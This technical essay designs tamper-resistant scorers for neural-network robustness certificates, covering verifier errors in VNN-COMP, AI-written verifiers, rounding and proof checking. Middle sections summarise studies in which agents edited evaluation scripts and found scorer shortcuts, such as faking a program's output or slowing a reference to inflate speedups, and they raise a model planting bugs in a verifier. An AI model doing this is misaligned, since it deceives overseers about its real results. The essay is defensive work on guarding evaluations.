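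Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool had found. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, so most of its 955 errors were probably corrupted counterexamples. SobolBox's two errors were probably false "robust" verdicts, because it samples a network's outputs and infers from the samples that no violation exists. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. The published counts don't show which kind of error the other tools made.

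The table also leaves out errors that nobody exposed. The organizers credited SobolBox with 204 correct "robust" verdicts, although it had proved none of them. ACT certified all 200 vision-transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN certified 123. ACT did not certify more cases than α,β-CROWN on any other benchmark. ACT's verdicts may all be right, but they closely resemble Marabou's in 2023. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed most of the images for which PGD could find an adversarial example.

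*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the previous competition also awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Under these rules, a tool gains on average by guessing "robust" if the chance that another tool refutes it is below 1 in 16.

#### Counterexamples close to the boundary

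Before 2026, the organizers accepted counterexamples whose inputs were outside the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could be counted as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organizers ran every counterexample through the network in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earned full points but did not count against a tool that had answered "robust".

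The results contain at least one such contradiction. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 cases, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which together cover every case. Vibecheck received credit for 17 counterexamples, so the two tools earned full points for opposite answers on at least one case.

A competition has to be fair to both tools, but a scorer can withhold the certificate. A margin this close to zero might change sign on another machine anyway.

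### When AI writes the verifier

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It came second in the competition and does not appear in the table of incorrect results. The organizers credited it with 1,947 "robust" verdicts in the main track. It also had the best score on the competition's version of SoundnessBench. The developers of α,β-CROWN had proposed that benchmark, but their tool lost points on it for its single error. The same group's older tool, nnenum, had 58 incorrect results.

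This is good evidence that AI can write a competitive verifier, but weaker evidence that Vibecheck is sound. No competing tool refuted any of its verdicts, but none refuted Marabou's vision-transformer verdicts in 2023 either. The people who supplied the competition networks were also not trying to mislead Vibecheck in particular.

If a new verifier takes two months to write, a scorer can use several and require them all to agree. Suppose each of two verifiers wrongly certifies 1% of non-robust photographs. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.01%. If the errors come from a faulty library that both use, both will be wrong on the same 1%. Two verifiers written by the same AI model may also share mistakes without sharing any code, because the model may implement the same layer incorrectly in both.

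The risk is greater if the model that writes the verifier also builds the defences. It might recognise the kind of mistake it tends to make, or deliberately leave one in the verifier to use later. People could read the code, but a fast verifier is a large program, and tests can miss errors. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, gives "makes stuff up" as the weakness of evidence from AI agents, and describes asking an agent to build and validate a tool, which then gave unexpected output in a demonstration. Formal verification instead produces proofs that a machine can check, but the modelling takes a lot of work.

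AI may reduce that work too. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to help develop the theory behind a rounding-aware certifier and write the formal proofs, then audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust the AI systems' reasoning. This seems a better model for scorers than trusting a large AI-written program just because it has passed its tests.

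### Agents that change the scorer

An agent that can edit the scorer can inflate its score without exploiting a bug. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents a folder containing a training script and an evaluation script, and asked them to improve a model for credit risk, CIFAR-10 photographs or film reviews. The instructions did not mention changing the evaluation, but the agents edited it in half of the runs. When agents could edit the evaluation, the reported scores were often higher than the true ones.

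The study used TinyLlama and Qwen1.5, two small and fairly old models, so it gives little indication of how often current agents would do this. It counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the edit's purpose. The rate was exactly one half for both models, and each of two agent designs was used in half of the runs, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never.

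The remedy was to compute the score with an untouched copy of the script outside the agent's folder. This reduced successful tampering to zero and increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%. In a separate test with scripted attacks, training code could still read the test labels on every run unless a second measure blocked access to them. With both measures in place, none of the scripted attacks succeeded.

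Even an agent that can't edit the scorer may be able to fool it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 computer tasks without showing them the scoring code. The models found shortcuts in 323 tasks, or 16%. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions, but it could pass by replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Because the models were told to look for shortcuts, the 16% doesn't measure how often agents cheat unprompted.

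Zhong and colleagues also let AI agents repair the scorers. One agent attacked a scorer, a second patched it, and a third confirmed that legitimate solutions still passed (sometimes this was done by running a known correct solution instead). The success rate of known attacks fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics cards, but only from 50% to 39% on a more varied set of terminal tasks. The KernelBench result seems more relevant here because all its tasks share one scoring program, as would all submissions for a certified reward.

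Access to the scorer's code made attacks easier. KernelBench rewards speed relative to a reference program, and one attack slowed down the reference, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers who could read the code found this approach twice, while those who couldn't never found it in 49 attempts. The leading verifiers' code is public, so an agent that builds defences can study it and test attacks on its own copy.

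A scorer for certified robustness should run on a separate machine and accept only data. Some common file formats for networks can run code when opened, which would let a submission alter the verifier. A plain list of layers and weights cannot do this unless the program that reads it has a bug.

### Accounting for rounding

Outward rounding is the simplest repair for errors in a verifier's own arithmetic. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three digits, for example, it stores 1/3 as the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. This makes the bounds slightly wider and the computation slower, especially on hardware that can't easily switch rounding direction. PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but they moved from a machine without a graphics card in 2025 to one with a card in 2026. Outward rounding doesn't cover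 errors in the deployed network's arithmetic or correct a wrong formula for a layer.

Murray's certifier covers the deployed network as well. It adds an allowance D for rounding to the ordinary Lipschitz check:

margin(x) > L · ε + D.

D is an upper bound on how far rounding can move the network's outputs, at x and at every other point in the ball. The certifier first confirms that no number can become too large for the format, then bounds the rounding error layer by layer.

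A rough calculation shows why this stops the attack in which Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer. The rounding error in a sum of n products is at most about n · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u = 2^−24 in single precision. Suppose 128 neurons each output about 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.1. The absolute values then add up to 12.8, so the error is at most 128 × 2^−24 × 12.8, or about 0.0001. If each neuron outputs a million instead, the maximum error is about 100. A margin is unlikely to exceed 100, so the certifier rejects the photograph.

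The allowance rules out few valid certificates, except on CIFAR-10. Murray recovered most of the lost certificates there by running the network in double precision before deployment and using the measurements to reduce D.

Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, apparently the only other public verifier that accounts for floating-point execution in networks of this size. In single precision, ERAN's GPU version certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Murray then made ERAN underestimate its rounding errors, which should have helped it, but it still lost most of its certificates on three networks. Murray's certifier did better on four of the five networks, almost tied on the fifth, and was more than ten times faster. The comparison probably favours Murray's method somewhat, because at least three of the networks come from earlier work on Lipschitz certification.

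Rocq checked the theory, but users still have to trust the program that issues the certificates, which is ordinary Python. They also have to trust that the deployed machine follows the standard rules for rounding, as the theory assumes. The program handles only fully connected networks with ReLUs.

### Proving the code or checking each verdict

Tobler, Syeda and Murray formally verified their certifier's program, so an ordinary bug like the one in auto_LiRPA should not occur. Their proof does not cover rounding in the deployed network, however, and this certifier issued the false certificates in Murray's tests. It is also too slow for large networks because it computes with exact fractions. A verified program that included Murray's rounding allowance would protect against both ordinary bugs and rounding errors, but neither certifier combines verification with the allowance yet.

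A complete verifier like α,β-CROWN would be much harder to prove free of bugs, because it is large and changes every year. Isac and colleagues introduced an alternative in 2022, in which the verifier writes a proof for each verdict and a small, separate program checks it. A follow-up by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describes such a proof as a tree that records every time the verifier split a problem into "this ReLU is on" and "this ReLU is off". At the end of each branch, a list of weights combines the remaining equations and limits into an obvious contradiction.

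Take the earlier example y = ReLU(x) − 0.5 · ReLU(2x) + 0.25. To prove that y is always above zero, the verifier assumes that y ≤ 0 and looks for a contradiction. Let f and g be the outputs of the two ReLUs. When both are on:

- y − f + 0.5g = 0.25
- f − x = 0
- g − 2x = 0

The proof for this branch is the list of weights 1, 1 and −0.5. Multiplying the equations by these weights and adding them gives y = 0.25, which contradicts y ≤ 0. When both ReLUs are off, the last two equations become f = 0 and g = 0, and the same weights give the same contradiction. The proof also needs a short lemma showing that the two ReLUs are always both on or both off.

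Finding the splits and weights can take a long time, but checking them needs only multiplication, addition and comparison. The checker can therefore be short and work in exact fractions. If rounding has made the verifier's weights slightly wrong, the contradiction fails, the checker rejects the proof and the agent loses the certificate. Rounding errors in the verifier therefore cannot produce a false certificate.

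The main drawback is the size of the proofs. Each list can have one weight for every equation, and the method uses at least two equations per ReLU. CNN-7 has about 230,000 ReLUs, so a full list would take about 3.7 megabytes at 8 bytes per weight. A proof with 10,000 branches would take 37 gigabytes for one photograph, although omitting zeros could reduce this a lot. Isac and colleagues also remove lemmas that the final contradictions don't use. On their benchmarks, this made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

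Most certificates at large radii would need no branching. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, branching added less than one percentage point of certified accuracy at 8/255, but almost 12 points at 2/255.

The proof method was designed for verifiers that use linear programs, and Zhou and colleagues note that it doesn't work with most other tools. The developers of NeuralSAT have since published their own way of generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require proofs for "robust" verdicts.

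Even a correct checker relies on the equations it receives. If a verifier translates average pooling wrongly and passes those equations to the checker, the proof may be valid for a different network. The checker should therefore build the equations directly from the submitted file. The proof would still assume exact arithmetic, so the deployed network's rounding needs a separate allowance.

With a trusted checker, the agent can run the verifier itself and submit the proofs. The scorer then does not need to trust the verifier, and the agent has to decide how much computation to use on each certificate. The scorer would have to reveal which photographs need proofs, so the agent should commit to its final network before seeing them, and the scorer should not reuse them for later submissions.

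### Networks that run on integers

Developers can avoid most of the rounding problem by deploying a network that calculates with integers, a form of fixed-point arithmetic. Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in any order and on any chip. With 8-bit weights and inputs, a sum of 3,072 products stays below about 101 million, so it fits in a 32-bit integer, which can hold up to about 2.1 billion.

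The network still has to round when it scales each layer's results back to 8 bits, but it can use a fixed rule. Interval bounds can handle this rounding as they did for the classifier that rounded its input. Complete verifiers that use linear constraints would have to allow for error at each rounding step or check many more cases. The network may also lose some accuracy. The scorer has to certify the integer version, confirm that no sum can overflow, and rely on the deployed software following the same rules.

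### Attacking certified photographs

One adversarial example inside a certified ball proves that the certificate is false, whatever caused the error. The scorer should therefore attack the photographs it has certified, using the deployed software and hardware. It can start PGD from the point where the verifier's bound was lowest, much as Jia and Rinard did when they searched for false certificates.

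Attacking only a sample saves time but may miss rare errors. Murray's attack refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates. An equally strong attack on 500 random certified digits would have had about a 72% chance of finding at least one false certificate.

When an attack refutes a certificate, the scorer should withhold the agent's whole score until someone has found the cause. The refutation shows that the scorer is unsound for this network, so other certificates may be false too. If the scorer removed only the refuted certificates, the agent would keep the reward for any false ones that the attack missed.

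An attack that finds nothing is much less informative than one that succeeds. Both AutoAttack and PGD missed the 206 examples planted in *SoundnessBench*, and an agent could use the same published training method to hide examples of its own.

### A scoring procedure

No published scorer appears to combine all these repairs. A scorer for image classifiers could do so in the following order:

1. Fix the threat model, the test photographs, the accuracy minimums and the list of allowed layers before the agent starts. For each type of layer, train small networks with planted adversarial examples and run the verifier on them. Repeat this after every software update, and ban any layer that produces a false certificate.
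2. Accept one data file that contains the complete network, including any rescaling of the input. Copy it to a machine that the agent cannot reach, and record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file.
3. Run the network exactly as users will run it, preferably in integer arithmetic. Discard the photographs it gets wrong, and stop if accuracy is below the minimum overall or for any class.
4. Attack the remaining photographs with PGD, and discard those with adversarial examples.
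5. Compute fast bounds that account for rounding. Pass the unsettled photographs to a complete verifier that writes proofs, with a fixed limit on the number of subproblems.
6. Check every proof with a small program that builds its own equations from the submitted file and includes an allowance for the deployed network's rounding. Count a photograph as "unknown" if its proof is missing, too large or invalid.
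7. Attack every certified photograph again with different methods. If an attack succeeds, withhold the whole score and investigate. If it brings a margin to within a small tolerance of zero, withdraw that certificate.
8. Report only the total score to the agent, rounded to the nearest half point, and limit the number of submissions.
9. Repeat steps 3 to 7 on the sealed test set for the final candidate. Add a second verifier that shares no code with the first, and have people look into any certificate on which the two disagree.
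10. Deploy only a file with the recorded fingerprint, on the software and hardware used for scoring.

During training, the scorer could skip the complete verifier in step 5 and attack only a sample in step 7. For the final reward, it should run every step in full. If no proof-writing verifier can handle the network, the scorer should use only the fast bounds from step 5, even though this lowers the score.
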